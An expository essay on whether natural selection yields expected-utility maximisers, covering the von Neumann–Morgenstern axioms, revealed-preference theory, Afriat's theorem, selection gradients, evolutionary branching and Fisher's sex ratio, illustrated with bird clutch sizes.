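# Does natural selection produce expected-utility maximisers? What the choices of evolved agents can and cannot reveal

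## Natural selection, preference and expected utility: the terms and the argument

Natural selection shapes how animals behave, and biologists, economists and philosophers disagree about whether that behaviour is rational in the economist's sense. A rational agent in this sense behaves as though it assigned a value to every possible outcome, weighted each value by the outcome's probability and chose the option with the highest total. If evolved animals behave like this, an observer should be able to infer these values from their choices. For example, a bird might lay five eggs in a season when it could have laid two or nine. Its ancestors' breeding success has shaped its clutch size, and the observer will readily conclude that the bird ranks five eggs above both alternatives. What can the observer conclude about how it ranks two against nine?

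Any answer depends on what it means for a bird to rank anything, and on what selection does to the ranking.

### Choice and fitness

An individual's *menu* is the set of options open to it on one occasion. The bird's menu, much simplified, has three clutch sizes. A *choice rule* is an inherited disposition that determines which option the individual picks from each menu, or the probability that it picks each option. The rule covers menus the individual may never face, so a single observed choice is only a small sample of it.

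*Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha 2011) points out that behavioural ecologists require only that behaviour be plastic to call it a "choice". In their usage, some fish and amphibians choose the size and number of their eggs, and some plants choose whether to germinate this year or wait for a better one. Jonathan Birch's review of Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) gives a reason for talking this way about organisms but not about artefacts. A flexible organism has a repertoire of behaviours, so it faces something like a choice even if it never deliberates, whereas a watch has no such repertoire, although its parts serve a common purpose.

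A *preference ordering* is a complete and transitive ranking of options, with ties allowed. It ranks the options once for all menus, whereas a choice rule specifies a pick for each menu separately. Some choice rules match an ordering, meaning that the individual always takes the highest-ranked option available. Others do not. A bird that took beetles over seeds, seeds over berries and berries over beetles would have a definite rule, but no ranking could reproduce it. Economists often use "preference" to mean more than a ranking. According to *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the preferences of economics are subjective states that, together with beliefs and physical constraints, determine action. For a germinating plant, an ordering can only be a compact description of what the plant does.

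*Fitness* here means an individual's expected number of surviving offspring. "Expected" has its statistical sense of an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so a bird with an even chance of raising four young or none has a fitness of two, although it will never raise exactly two. *Natural selection* is the change in a population that occurs when individuals differ in inherited traits and those traits cause differences in fitness. Types with higher fitness leave more descendants and become more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that population genetics studies changing gene ratios, not the fortunes of single organisms. One bird's luck with one brood therefore has little effect on whether a choice rule spreads or declines, which depends on how all the rule's carriers fare.

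### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave this idea its modern foundation in 1944. They started from an agent's preferences over lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and asked what conditions those preferences must meet for utilities to exist. Textbooks usually give these conditions as four axioms. Suppose that a bird likes caterpillars best, beetles next and seeds least.

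- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Offered a beetle and a seed, the bird has some attitude to the pair, even if the attitude is a tie.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C. If caterpillars beat beetles and beetles beat seeds, then caterpillars beat seeds.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A 70% chance of a caterpillar, with a seed otherwise, might be worth just as much to the bird as a certain beetle.
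- *Independence*: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds. If the bird prefers a caterpillar to a beetle, it prefers a coin toss for a caterpillar or a seed to a coin toss for a beetle or a seed.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences obey these conditions, we can assign a utility to every outcome so that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. In the continuity example, we can give the seed a utility of 0 and the caterpillar a utility of 1. The beetle must then have a utility of 0.7, because the bird is indifferent between a beetle and a lottery with a 70% chance of the caterpillar and a 30% chance of the seed. An even chance of caterpillar or seed has an expected utility of 0.5, so we can predict that the bird will turn it down for a beetle.

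Only the choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If the seed is assigned 10 and the caterpillar 30, the beetle has a utility of 24 and the even gamble 20, and every ranking stays the same. Utility is therefore unique up to scale and zero point, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales (the step from seed to beetle is 7/3 of the step from beetle to caterpillar), but "this outcome has twice the utility of that one" has no meaning until someone has fixed the zero.

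The theorem derives utilities from preferences among gambles, so an observer who saw only choices among options with certain outcomes could at best learn how the agent ranks them. On the orthodox reading, which Okasha sets out, a utility function represents preferences without explaining them. If a beetle has a utility of 0.7 for a bird, that number summarises what the bird would choose and is not the reason it takes the beetle. The theorem also doesn't establish which agents, if any, satisfy the axioms. Independence has always been the most disputed of the four. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais argued that it was neither a plausible description of people nor a compelling norm, and later experiments found that people systematically violate it.

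### Three claims about evolved agents

"Animals maximise expected utility" can mean at least three things, and writers on evolution slide easily from one to another.

The claim that an organism is a maximiser may mean only that it behaves *as if* it maximised something, which biologists call a *goal function*. In this sense, the claim is true if a preference ordering fits the organism's pattern of behaviour.

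A further claim, that the goal function is fitness, can be false even where the as-if claim holds. An animal might reliably maximise the energy it gains per hour, yet energy might be a poor guide to offspring where it lives. Even when behaviour is an adaptation, the relevant quantity may not be the obvious one. Birch describes the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus*, some of whose workers seal the nest from the outside each evening and die in the cold. The pursuit of their own survival cannot explain this behaviour. It makes sense if the relevant quantity is inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are.

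The last claim is that the organism contains a mechanism that computes utilities and compares them. The economist Herbert Gintis (2006), in *Towards a Unified Behavioral Science*, accepts this, at least for animals with brains. He maintains that expected utility is "not simply an 'as if' story", and cites neuroscientific work in which neural firing rates encode the payoffs of the alternatives and the brain selects the highest rate. But fitness-maximising behaviour does not require such a mechanism. A bird that stopped laying once the clutch pressed firmly enough against its belly might lay the number of eggs that maximises its fitness in almost every season, without its brain representing the value of nine eggs. Robert Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* discusses the book's more extreme example of a cactus, whose spines a biologist can treat as a strategy for surviving herbivores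 even though the cactus has no psychology. A brain could also compute and compare utilities accurately but fail to maximise fitness, because the utilities tracked sweetness rather than offspring.

### The argument from selection to expected utility

With these claims apart, the case for evolved expected-utility maximisers can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Selection keeps the choice rule with the highest fitness.
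2. That rule picks the fittest option from every menu.
3. Such picks form one consistent ordering of the options.
4. Over risky options, the ordering obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

Therefore evolved individuals maximise expected utility, and their choices reveal the utilities.

The conclusion is that the individual maximises expected utility and that an observer can recover its utilities by watching its choices. The bird's five eggs are relevant to both claims, but they are a more immediate problem for the second. The argument doesn't require the bird to compute anything.

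William Cooper defended a version of this argument in 1987. He used the postulates of the statistician Leonard Savage, who extended expected utility to situations where the probabilities are not given, so that an agent's choices fix its degrees of belief as well as its utilities. *The Evolutionary Derivation of Inductive Logic (Part I)* (Cooper, 2001) presents a theorem that organisms conform to Savage's postulates if their choice strategies are evolutionarily stable, meaning that rare mutants cannot displace those strategies. Since the postulates yield a theory of subjective probability, Cooper took the result as a step towards reducing logic to biology.

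Gintis states the argument almost premise by premise. Given what an organism's senses currently register, each action open to it leads to various numbers of offspring with various probabilities. The action's fitness is the average number of offspring, weighted by those probabilities. An organism with an optimised brain takes the available action with the highest fitness. Because fitness is a single number, an organism that takes A over B and B over C will also take A over C. The argument depends heavily on the phrase "with an optimised brain", which assumes that selection has already produced the best rule for the environment in question. The ordering also holds only for a fixed sensory state, as Gintis recognises when he makes preferences depend on hunger, fear and recent experience.

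For risky options he adds a short derivation. Let pⱼ(x) be the probability that action x results in j offspring. The expected number of offspring is

ψ(x) = Σⱼ j · pⱼ(x).

Now let a lottery L lead to action xᵢ with probability qᵢ. The chance of j offspring under L is Σᵢ qᵢ pⱼ(xᵢ), and regrouping the sums gives the lottery's own expected number:

ψ(L) = Σᵢ qᵢ ψ(xᵢ).

This has the form of an expected utility, with ψ as the utility function. Suppose that a bird nesting in a hedge raises four young or none with equal probability, so ψ is 2 for the hedge, and that a bird nesting in reeds always raises one, so ψ is 1 for the reeds. If a bird nests in the hedge with probability 1/4 and in the reeds with probability 3/4, its expected brood is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.25. Counting the outcomes directly (four young with probability 1/8, one with probability 3/4, none with probability 1/8) gives the same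 figure.

A ranking by ψ satisfies all four axioms. It is complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. It is continuous because some mixture of a high value and a low one will equal any given value in between. It satisfies independence because mixing the same third option into two lotteries at the same odds narrows the gap between their values without reversing it. This argument assumes that organisms rank options by expected offspring, and doesn't show that selection favours such organisms. Okasha argues that when the same chance event affects every carrier of a rule at once, the rule with the most expected offspring need not be the one that takes over the population.

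According to Okasha, those who link evolution with expected utility include the biologists Stephen Stearns, in 2000, and H. Allen Orr, in 2007, as well as Cooper and, in a 2009 book, Gintis. The idea appeals across fields partly because the two theories seem to share a structure, since rational agents maximise utility and selection, on a common view of evolution, maximises fitness. Selection also produces creatures that look well designed for a purpose, and many philosophers and economists regard expected-utility maximisation as part of pursuing a purpose well. The link has practical attractions too. Biologists already borrow economists' optimisation methods to model foraging and breeding. Economists would gain a reason to expect the consistent choice they had simply assumed, and Gintis hoped that the result would give the behavioural sciences a common model of the individual.

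Price, Brown and Curry, in a 2007 commentary on Gintis, denied that standard evolutionary theory predicts individuals who maximise rationality. The opening premise is also less secure than the phrase "survival of the fittest" suggests. Gintis conceded that no one had yet given a formal proof for cases where the fitness of a behaviour depends on what others in the population do, though he thought the informal arguments no weaker there. According to Wilson, Okasha's 2018 book finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximises fitness, and leaves the claim that organisms are well adapted to be defended empirically, case by case.

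Cooper himself had doubts about the last step. Two years after his first derivation, he published *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* (1989), which reported that in nontrivial evolutionary models the fittest behaviour does not always follow the norms of decision theory as people ordinarily apply them. It can sometimes be adaptive to bet on one event while knowing that the probabilities favour another. One response that interested him was that the classical criterion of rationality may be wrong, or at least incomplete, and that evolutionary theory should supply a better one.

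## What one choice reveals about the options not chosen

The argument from selection to expected utility assumes that an evolved individual's choices fit one consistent ordering of its options. Since the 1930s, economists have studied what an observer must see to conclude that someone's choices fit such an ordering. They call inferring an ordering from observed choices alone *revealed preference*. If a bird lays five eggs when it could have laid two or nine, that single choice doesn't show how it ranks two against nine.

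### Three clutch sizes

There are 13 ways to rank three options, here laying two, five or nine eggs, if ties are allowed. Six have no ties, three have a tie for first place, three have a tie for last, and one has all three tied. A bird that follows a ranking chooses an option ranked first, alone or tied, so if it lays five eggs, five must be ranked first. This is true of six of the 13 rankings. Two of those six put two eggs above nine, two put nine above two, and two have them tied, so the observer still cannot tell how the bird ranks two against nine.

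This count assumes that the bird follows a ranking at all, which is also in doubt. Suppose that its choice rule picks exactly one clutch size from every menu of two or three. There are three menus of two, with two possible picks each, and one menu of three, with three possible picks, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible rules. Eight of them pick five eggs from the full menu:

| Pick from five and two | Pick from five and nine | Pick from two and nine | Strict ranking that fits |
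| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| five | five | two | five, two, nine |
| five | five | nine | five, nine, two |
| five | nine | two | none |
| five | nine | nine | none |
| two | five | two | none |
| two | five | nine | none |
| two | nine | two | none |
| two | nine | nine | none |

Only two of the eight rules come from a strict ranking, meaning one without ties. Another two are circular, for example taking five over two, two over nine and nine over five. The remaining four rank the sizes consistently in pairs, but take the second-best or the worst when all three are available. Such a rule need not be strange. A bird would follow the fifth row of the table if it laid the smaller clutch whenever it had two options and the middle one whenever it had three. An observer who saw only the five eggs could not distinguish that bird from one that followed a strict ranking.

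### The weak and strong axioms

Economists first worked on this problem for shoppers. In 1938, Paul Samuelson set out to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without "the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, explain how he replaced utility with a condition on purchases. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals the first to be better. Samuelson's *weak axiom* requires that she never also reveal the second to be better than the first. The observer needed prices and income to work out which other baskets the shopper could have bought. Someone watching a bird has no such record, and must first establish that it really could have laid nine eggs.

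The same axiom applies to options without prices. If an individual picks one option when another is on the menu, it must not pick the second from any menu that includes the first. All six misfit rules in the table break this axiom, because an individual following any of them picks five eggs from the full menu but rejects five eggs when they are paired with at least one of the other two options.

When an observer sees only some of the possible menus, however, choices can obey the weak axiom without matching any ranking. The bird that takes beetles over seeds, seeds over berries and berries over beetles satisfies the axiom if the observer sees only those three pairs, because no choice directly reverses another. Samuelson suspected early on that he would have to rule out contradictions along chains of three or more choices, and he delayed publication while the question was open. In 1950 Hendrik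 Houthakker supplied the stronger condition, the *strong axiom*, which forbids cycles of any length. If the bird picks beetles over seeds and seeds over berries, it must not pick berries when beetles are available. Bossert and Suzumura report that, for shoppers, Rose proved in 1958 that the weak axiom guarantees transitivity when there are two goods, and Gale showed in 1960 that it does not when there are more.

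Kenneth Arrow took the question beyond shopping in 1959. He showed that if an observer knows the choices from every finite menu, the weak axiom alone guarantees a complete and transitive ranking. Amartya Sen found in 1971 that the choices from every menu of up to three options are enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* explains that the weak and strong axioms coincide once the choices cover all of these menus.

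The bird with the circular tastes shows why menus of three matter. If it is offered beetles, seeds and berries together, any pick will contradict one of its earlier choices. If it takes the beetles, for instance, it passes up the berries that it earlier chose over beetles. Larger circles need no separate check because they always contain a circle of three. Suppose a bird takes A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. If it takes A over C, then A, C and D form a circle. If it takes C over A, then A, B and C do.

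### Afriat's theorem

Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the observer knows what the shopper would buy at every combination of prices and income. In 1967, Sydney Afriat asked what could be learned from a finite list of purchases. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) sets out his answer. One basket is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought the first when the second cost no more, or if a chain of such purchases connects the two. *Afriat's theorem* states that some utility function accounts for the whole list if and only if the shopper never buys a basket when another basket that is revealed preferred to it would have cost less.

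Suppose bread costs £1 a loaf and apples cost £2 each in the first week, and a shopper spends £10 on two loaves and four apples. In the second week the prices swap, and she spends £10 on four loaves and two apples. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for £8. Her first purchase therefore reveals the first basket to be at least as good as the second, yet she passes it up in the second week although it would have saved her £2.

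The theorem also turns the test into arithmetic. A utility function exists if and only if we can give each purchase t a utility U and a positive number λ, the value of an extra pound at that time, so that for every pair of purchases s and t

Uₛ − Uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket s at prices t − cost of basket t at prices t).

For this shopper, the two inequalities are U₂ − U₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and U₁ − U₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂). This is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are both positive, so no utility function fits her purchases.

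If she had shopped only once, she would have passed automatically, because there would have been no second purchase to contradict the first. Passing also doesn't identify the shopper's utility function, because if one function fits the list, many others do too. Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out that one of them will always be continuous, increasing in the quantity of goods, and concave, which roughly means that extra goods add less and less utility. An observer therefore cannot use data of this kind to test whether the shopper's utility has these properties.

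Afriat's result assumes that a small change could always improve a basket. Without this assumption, any list of purchases could come from a shopper who was indifferent to everything. Economists readily accept it because most shoppers would rather have a little more of something. It is less natural for clutch sizes, because beyond some point extra eggs leave the parents with more chicks than they can feed.

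### How many choices would settle the matter

With ten clutch sizes instead of three, there are 45 pairs. If the observer sees the bird's pick from each pair and finds no circles, those picks determine a strict ranking of all ten. The picks can form 2⁴⁵ patterns, but only about 3.6 million of these match a strict ranking, so a bird that picked at random would pass the no-circles test about once in ten million attempts, compared with three times out of four when there are three options.

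The bird's picks from pairs don't show what it would choose from larger menus. Adding the 120 menus of three would let the observer apply Sen's result, but the bird might still depart from its ranking when it has four options. The observer would need picks from all 1,013 menus of two or more options to see the complete choice rule.

An observer who assumes consistency needs far fewer menus. The observer offers the bird all ten options, removes the one it picks, and repeats this with the remaining options until the bird has chosen from the last two. These nine menus produce a full ranking, but they would produce one for any bird, because the observer removes each option once the bird picks it, so no later choice can contradict an earlier one. With three clutch sizes, a bird that picks five from the full menu and then two from the remaining pair appears to rank them five, two, nine. Four of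 the eight rules in the table would produce the same two picks, but only one of the four comes from that ranking.

Economists rarely see enough menus either. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), they usually assume a family of utility functions, use the observed choices to estimate which member fits best, and predict the remaining choices from it. An observer of birds could do something similar by assuming that the value of a clutch rises with its size to a single peak and then falls. If a bird that could lay any number of eggs from two to nine lays five, the observer can infer that it ranks four above three and six above seven. But two and nine are on opposite sides of the peak, so the bird could rank either above the other. If the observer also assumed that value falls equally fast on both sides, two eggs (three below the peak) would rank above nine (four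 above it), but the bird's choice provides no evidence for that assumption.

Wild birds also breed only a few times, so a field observer may want to combine the choices of many individuals. This is safe only if the birds share a choice rule. Suppose that, from best to worst, one bird ranks the clutch sizes five, two, nine, another ranks them two, nine, five, and a third ranks them nine, five, two. Each bird is consistent, but two out of three choose five over two, two out of three choose two over nine, and two out of three choose nine over five. An observer who treated the majority pick as the choice of a typical bird would infer cyclic preferences that none of the birds has.

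### From an ordering to the size of the differences

Suppose the observer has somehow established that the bird ranks five eggs first, two second and nine last. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 reproduce its choices, but so do 10, 1 and 0, or any other numbers in the same order. Two eggs could be almost as good as five or barely better than nine.

Choices between lotteries can tell these cases apart if the individual obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose the observer again sets a bird's utility for a caterpillar at 1 and for a seed at 0, and wants to find its utility for a beetle. The observer first offers the bird a choice between a certain beetle and an even chance of a caterpillar or a seed. If the bird takes the beetle, the beetle's utility is at least 0.5. The observer then raises the chance of a caterpillar to 75%. If the bird now takes the gamble, the beetle's utility is at most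 0.75. The next gamble has a 62.5% chance of a caterpillar, halfway between the first two, and each further choice halves the remaining range. After seven choices, the observer knows the beetle's utility to within 0.01. With ten foods, eight lie between the best and the worst, so finding their utilities takes 56 choices once the ranking is known.

This procedure assigns the beetle a utility for any bird that switches from the beetle to the gamble at some probability, even if the bird's other choices violate expected utility. The observer can test for such violations by using the utilities to predict choices that weren't used to calculate them. Suppose the beetle has a utility of 0.7 and a berry, measured the same way, has a utility of 0.4. The bird should then be indifferent between a certain berry and a gamble between a beetle and a seed when the chance of the beetle is 0.4/0.7, or about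 57%. If the bird still chooses the gamble over the berry when that chance is 45%, no assignment of utilities explains all of its choices.

This method works poorly for clutch sizes. An experimenter can offer an animal gambles over food, but a nesting bird hardly ever has to choose between two eggs for certain and a gamble between five and nine. Without such choices, even a complete record of its clutches would reveal at most how the bird ranks the clutch sizes.

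### Ties

So far, we have taken a pick to show that the chosen option is at least as good as its rivals, but the individual may have had no preference between them. A bird that is indifferent among all three clutch sizes could lay any number from any menu. All 24 choice rules, including the circular ones, are therefore compatible with a tie among all three sizes. If the observer allows ties without independent evidence for them, no set of single picks can count against the existence of a ranking.

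One remedy is to offer the same menu repeatedly. If the bird sometimes takes beetles and sometimes berries in the same conditions, the observer can record both as acceptable. A full record for three options would then list the acceptable options on each menu. Only 13 of the 189 possible records match a ranking, so the test can again detect choices that don't fit one.

Even this may not identify a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an individual who accepts either of two options may be indifferent between them or may be unable to compare them. The difference matters because the completeness axiom allows indifference but not incomparability. Philosophers have proposed testing for it by making one option slightly better, such as by adding a seed to the beetle. If the bird was indifferent, it should now always take the beetle with the seed. If it still accepts either option,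 the beetle and the berry were probably incomparable. The test assumes that the bird values the extra seed, which the observer would have to establish from other choices.

An evolved choice rule could also leave two options unranked for the simpler reason that the animal never has to choose between them. For example, if birds that can lay five eggs never have to choose between laying two and laying nine, selection may not have settled which they would take.

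### Choice and belief

A more fundamental objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in a 2012 book that inferring preferences from choices requires knowing what the chooser believes. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam prefers wasabi to the alternatives would predict her later food choices poorly.

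Animals raise the same difficulty, even if we hesitate to call their internal states beliefs. If a bird eats a seed beside a caterpillar that looks like a twig, it hasn't revealed that it prefers seeds, since it may not have detected the caterpillar. What an animal has learned about its surroundings can also mislead an observer. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, model a forager that inherits a utility function over foods but learns how likely it is to obtain each food in each place. Suppose it assigns a utility of 3 to a beetle and 2 to a berry. If it has a 50% chance of finding a beetle under a log and a 90% chance of finding a berry on a bush, the log has an expected utility of 1.5 and the bush 1.8. It goes to the bush although it ranks beetles higher. An observer who knows neither the forager's utilities nor what it has learned cannot tell whether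 it chose the bush because it prefers berries or because it is more likely to find one.

A bird's beliefs also affect the utilities inferred from its choices between lotteries. When a bird switches to the gamble at a 70% chance of a caterpillar, the observer infers that a beetle has a utility of 0.7. But if long experience has led the bird to treat the 70% chance as 50%, the correct figure is 0.5. Savage's version of expected utility avoids this error, but it requires many more choices and further consistency conditions.

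Johanna Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that observers need to know something about beliefs, but denies that this defeats revealed preference. In her view, beliefs belong in the description of the options. When Sam chose the wasabi, she chose what she took to be avocado cream, and we can still treat her preference for that option, so described, as a pattern in her choices. According to Beck, Thoma proposes that the description of an option must fit what the agent believes about it and include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change what the agent chooses.

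Beck objects that this second requirement reintroduces motives, because the features that change an agent's choices are the ones it cares about. Anyone who describes the options correctly must therefore already know something about the agent's preferences. Thoma's position can be partly defended, since an experimenter can find out which features matter by varying them one at a time and watching whether the choice changes. But this requires still more menus, and the observer must still know what the options were from the chooser's point of view, as Hausman and Thoma agree. For the bird with five eggs, that means knowing whether its choice rule responds to the number of eggs or only to something that usually varies with it, such as the pressure of the clutch against its belly.

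## First-order conditions: what an evolved optimum says about other options

An observer who has only an animal's choices needs to see it choose from many menus to infer how it ranks the options. Biologists can often also assume that selection shaped the choice. If selection has settled on five eggs, a rule of laying slightly more or slightly fewer cannot have higher fitness. The observer therefore learns something about clutch sizes the bird did not lay, but only about those close to five.

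### The selection gradient

Suppose that everyone in a population has the same inherited trait value x, and a mutant with the value y appears. The mutant's *invasion fitness*, written sₓ(y), is its long-run growth rate while it is rare. Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998), in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching*, start from a population that has stopped growing or shrinking. A mutant identical to the residents then has a growth rate of zero, so sₓ(x) = 0. For a mutant that differs slightly,

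sₓ(y) ≈ D(x) × (y − x).

Here D(x) is the *selection gradient*, the change in a mutant's fitness per small change in its trait, measured at the residents' value. If the gradient is positive, mutants with slightly larger values spread and replace the residents, and if it is negative, mutants with slightly smaller values do. The population's trait keeps changing until the gradient reaches zero or the trait reaches the limit of its range. A type is *uninvadable* if no rare mutant can displace it. The *first-order condition* is that the gradient must be zero at any uninvadable type inside the range of possible traits.

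To apply it to the bird, treat clutch size as a continuous quantity and suppose that a chick in a clutch of n survives with probability 1 − n/10, because larger broods share the same food. The expected number of survivors is

W(n) = n(1 − n/10) = n − n²/10.

The first term is the benefit of laying n eggs and the second is the cost. An extra egg adds 1 to the benefit and roughly n/5 to the cost, so the two balance at five eggs. The marginal cost is 0.6 at three eggs, where selection favours larger clutches, and 1.4 at seven, where it favours smaller ones. Very close to five, clutch size barely affects the number of survivors. A rule that averages 4.9 eggs yields 2.499 survivors against 2.5, a gap that chance can easily outweigh.

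The condition lets an observer infer a rate of exchange between two goods. Suppose a bird has 10 grams of material for its clutch and lays five eggs of 2 grams each. With n eggs, each egg has a mass of 10/n grams, so at five eggs a small increase in number reduces the mass of each egg at a rate of 0.4 grams per added egg. If selection no longer favours a change in either direction, the gain in fitness from the extra number must equal the loss from the lower mass. At this point, one more egg is worth 0.4 grams on every egg in the clutch. The observer has to know the 10-gram limit to work this out, and the rate holds only near five eggs of 2 grams. It doesn't show whether two eggs of 5 grams would be better than nine eggs of 1.1 grams.

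### Two fitness functions with the same peak

The limits of the inference are clearest when two different fitness functions predict the same clutch. Compare W with

V(n) = ln n − n/5.

The slope of V is 1/n − 1/5, which is also zero at n = 5. V is the logarithm of n × e^(−n/5), the expected number of survivors if each extra egg cuts every chick's chance of survival by the same proportion instead of by the same amount. Taking logarithms doesn't change the ranking of the clutches.

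| Clutch size | W(n) | V(n) | Expected survivors if V is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.29 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.59 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.61 | 1.84 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0.59 | 1.81 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 0.55 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.48 | 1.62 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 1.49 |

Two eggs are better than nine under W but worse under V. Both functions peak at five, where the gradient is zero, so selection would produce a five-egg bird in either case. Even if we know that selection produced the clutch, we can't tell from it which of the rejected options is fitter. We can rule out only the fitness functions that don't peak at five.

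The most direct way to distinguish W from V through a bird's choices is to offer only two eggs and nine. Many other menus would not help because both functions rank the options the same way, such as three eggs above eight, or four above seven. W ties four and six while V puts six very slightly ahead, but a choice between them could reveal this only if the bird were sensitive to a difference of about half a percent. Even a clear choice between two and nine would be evidence about fitness only if wild birds had faced that menu often enough for selection to shape their response.

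An observer could instead measure fitness by moving eggs between nests to make broods of two and nine, then counting the survivors. Under W, the broods of two should produce 0.7 more survivors on average, and under V, 0.15 fewer. If chicks live or die independently, twenty nests of each size would usually be enough to tell W from V. Differences near the peak are much harder to detect. Under W, five eggs beat four by only 0.1 survivors, and the observer would need nearly 900 nests of each size to reduce the standard error to half that difference. Even perfect measurements of broods of four, five and six would not settle whether two eggs are better than nine, because two curves can agree at those sizes and differ at nine.

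### Zero gradients without a maximum

In both of these functions, the point of zero gradient is a peak. But a curve is also flat at the bottom of a valley, and when an individual's fitness depends on what others do, it can be flat everywhere. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, analyses the Stag Hunt, a standard game in which two hunters must both go for the stag to catch it, while either can catch a hare alone. A stag is worth R to each hunter and a hare is worth 1. If an individual goes for the stag with probability x and its partner with probability y, its fitness is

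w(x, y) = xyR + 1 − x.

The gradient is yR − 1. When R is 3, the gradient is zero if everyone hunts stags with probability 1/3, and at that point every probability of stag hunting is equally fit. The point is unstable, because if stag hunting becomes slightly more common, it becomes fitter than hare hunting and spreads further. The two uninvadable outcomes are everyone hunting stags and everyone hunting hares, and the gradient is not zero at either. When everyone hunts stags, the gradient is 2, but the probability of stag hunting cannot rise above 1.

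A stranger case is a population that evolves towards a fitness minimum. To see how this can happen, we need two second derivatives of sₓ(y) at the point x* where the gradient is zero. Let b be the curvature of fitness as the mutant's trait y varies, and let a be the curvature as the residents' trait x varies. Geritz and colleagues show that the two answer different questions:

- Nearby mutants cannot invade a population at x* if b < 0, so that x* is a peak for mutants.
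- A population near x* evolves towards it if a > b.

The second condition, which Ilan Eshel gave in 1983, follows from requiring the gradient to be positive below x* and negative above it. The gradient must therefore fall as the residents' trait rises. Its rate of change is b plus the mixed derivative of sₓ(y) with respect to x and y. Because sₓ(x) is zero for every x, the mixed derivative equals −(a + b)/2. The gradient's rate of change is therefore (b − a)/2, which is negative exactly when a > b.

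The second condition can hold even when b is positive. If b > 0 and a > b, the population evolves towards x* even though x* is a valley. Once the population is there, mutants on both sides can invade, and it splits into two types that move further apart. This process is called *evolutionary branching*.

Branching cannot happen for a bird whose fitness depends only on its own clutch. The mutant's advantage is then F(y) − F(x) for some fixed function F, so b is the curvature of F at x* and a = −b. The population moves towards x* only if the curvature is negative, which makes x* a local peak. Branching requires the fitness landscape to change as the population moves. Each step towards x* then improves on the previous position but also makes that region more crowded.

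Geritz and colleagues demonstrate this with a version of a model by Howard Levene. We can think of the trait as bill size and the three equally large patches as holding small, medium and large seeds. Young birds scatter at random and survive according to how well their bills suit the patch. The survivors in each patch then compete on equal terms for its limited places. Survival follows a bell-shaped curve of width σ around each patch's ideal bill size, and the ideals in neighbouring patches are a distance d apart. The population always evolves towards medium bills, which are uninvadable if d/σ is below about 1.22 and a branching point if it is above that value.

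When d/σ = 1.5, a mutant whose bill is half a width larger than medium survives 1.87 times as well as a medium-billed resident in the large-seed patch, 0.88 times as well in the medium-seed patch and 0.42 times as well in the small-seed patch. The average is 1.06, so the mutant spreads, and by symmetry so does one whose bill is half a width smaller. When d/σ = 1, the average is 0.96 and both mutants die out. A biologist who visited the first population just before it split would find medium bills everywhere, but would be wrong to infer that a medium bill was the fittest available.

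After branching, two types persist when d/σ is between 1.22 and 2.10, and above 2.10 the population ends up with three specialists. The birds in the model reproduce asexually, but in a sexual population interbreeding would keep producing intermediate birds. Branching also requires individuals to affect one another in at least two ways, such as by depleting two kinds of food. If they competed for only one resource, the type that could survive on the least of it would exclude the others.

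### Equilibria where the options are equally fit

Once the small-billed and large-billed types have settled at stable numbers, both have a growth rate of zero, so neither is fitter. Alternatives often have equal fitness when the value of an option falls as more individuals take it. The best-known example is the sex ratio, which Ronald Fisher explained in 1930.

Every young animal has one father and one mother. Suppose that 60 males and 40 females together produce 120 young. The average male then has two and the average female has three, so a parent with ten daughters can expect 30 grandchildren and a parent with ten sons can expect 20. Rules that produce more daughters therefore spread, which reduces the shortage of females. When half of the 100 adults are male, 120 young average 2.4 per adult of either sex, and a parent of ten can expect 24 grandchildren whatever its mix of sons and daughters.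 The argument assumes that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise and that mates pair at random across the population.

We can write a parent's expected grandchildren, up to a constant, as

p/x + (1 − p)/(1 − x),

where p is its own proportion of sons and x is the proportion of males in the population. For any given x this is a straight line in p. At x = 1/2 the line is flat, so b is zero and no proportion of sons is a peak. But a is positive, so the population returns to equality after a disturbance. A parent that has a daughter at this equilibrium reveals no preference for daughters. Even if it could pick the sex of its young, and picked daughters every time, it would gain and lose nothing. The population's ratio is also uninformative about any single parent, because equal numbers of all-son and all-daughter parents would maintain it as well as parents who each produced both.

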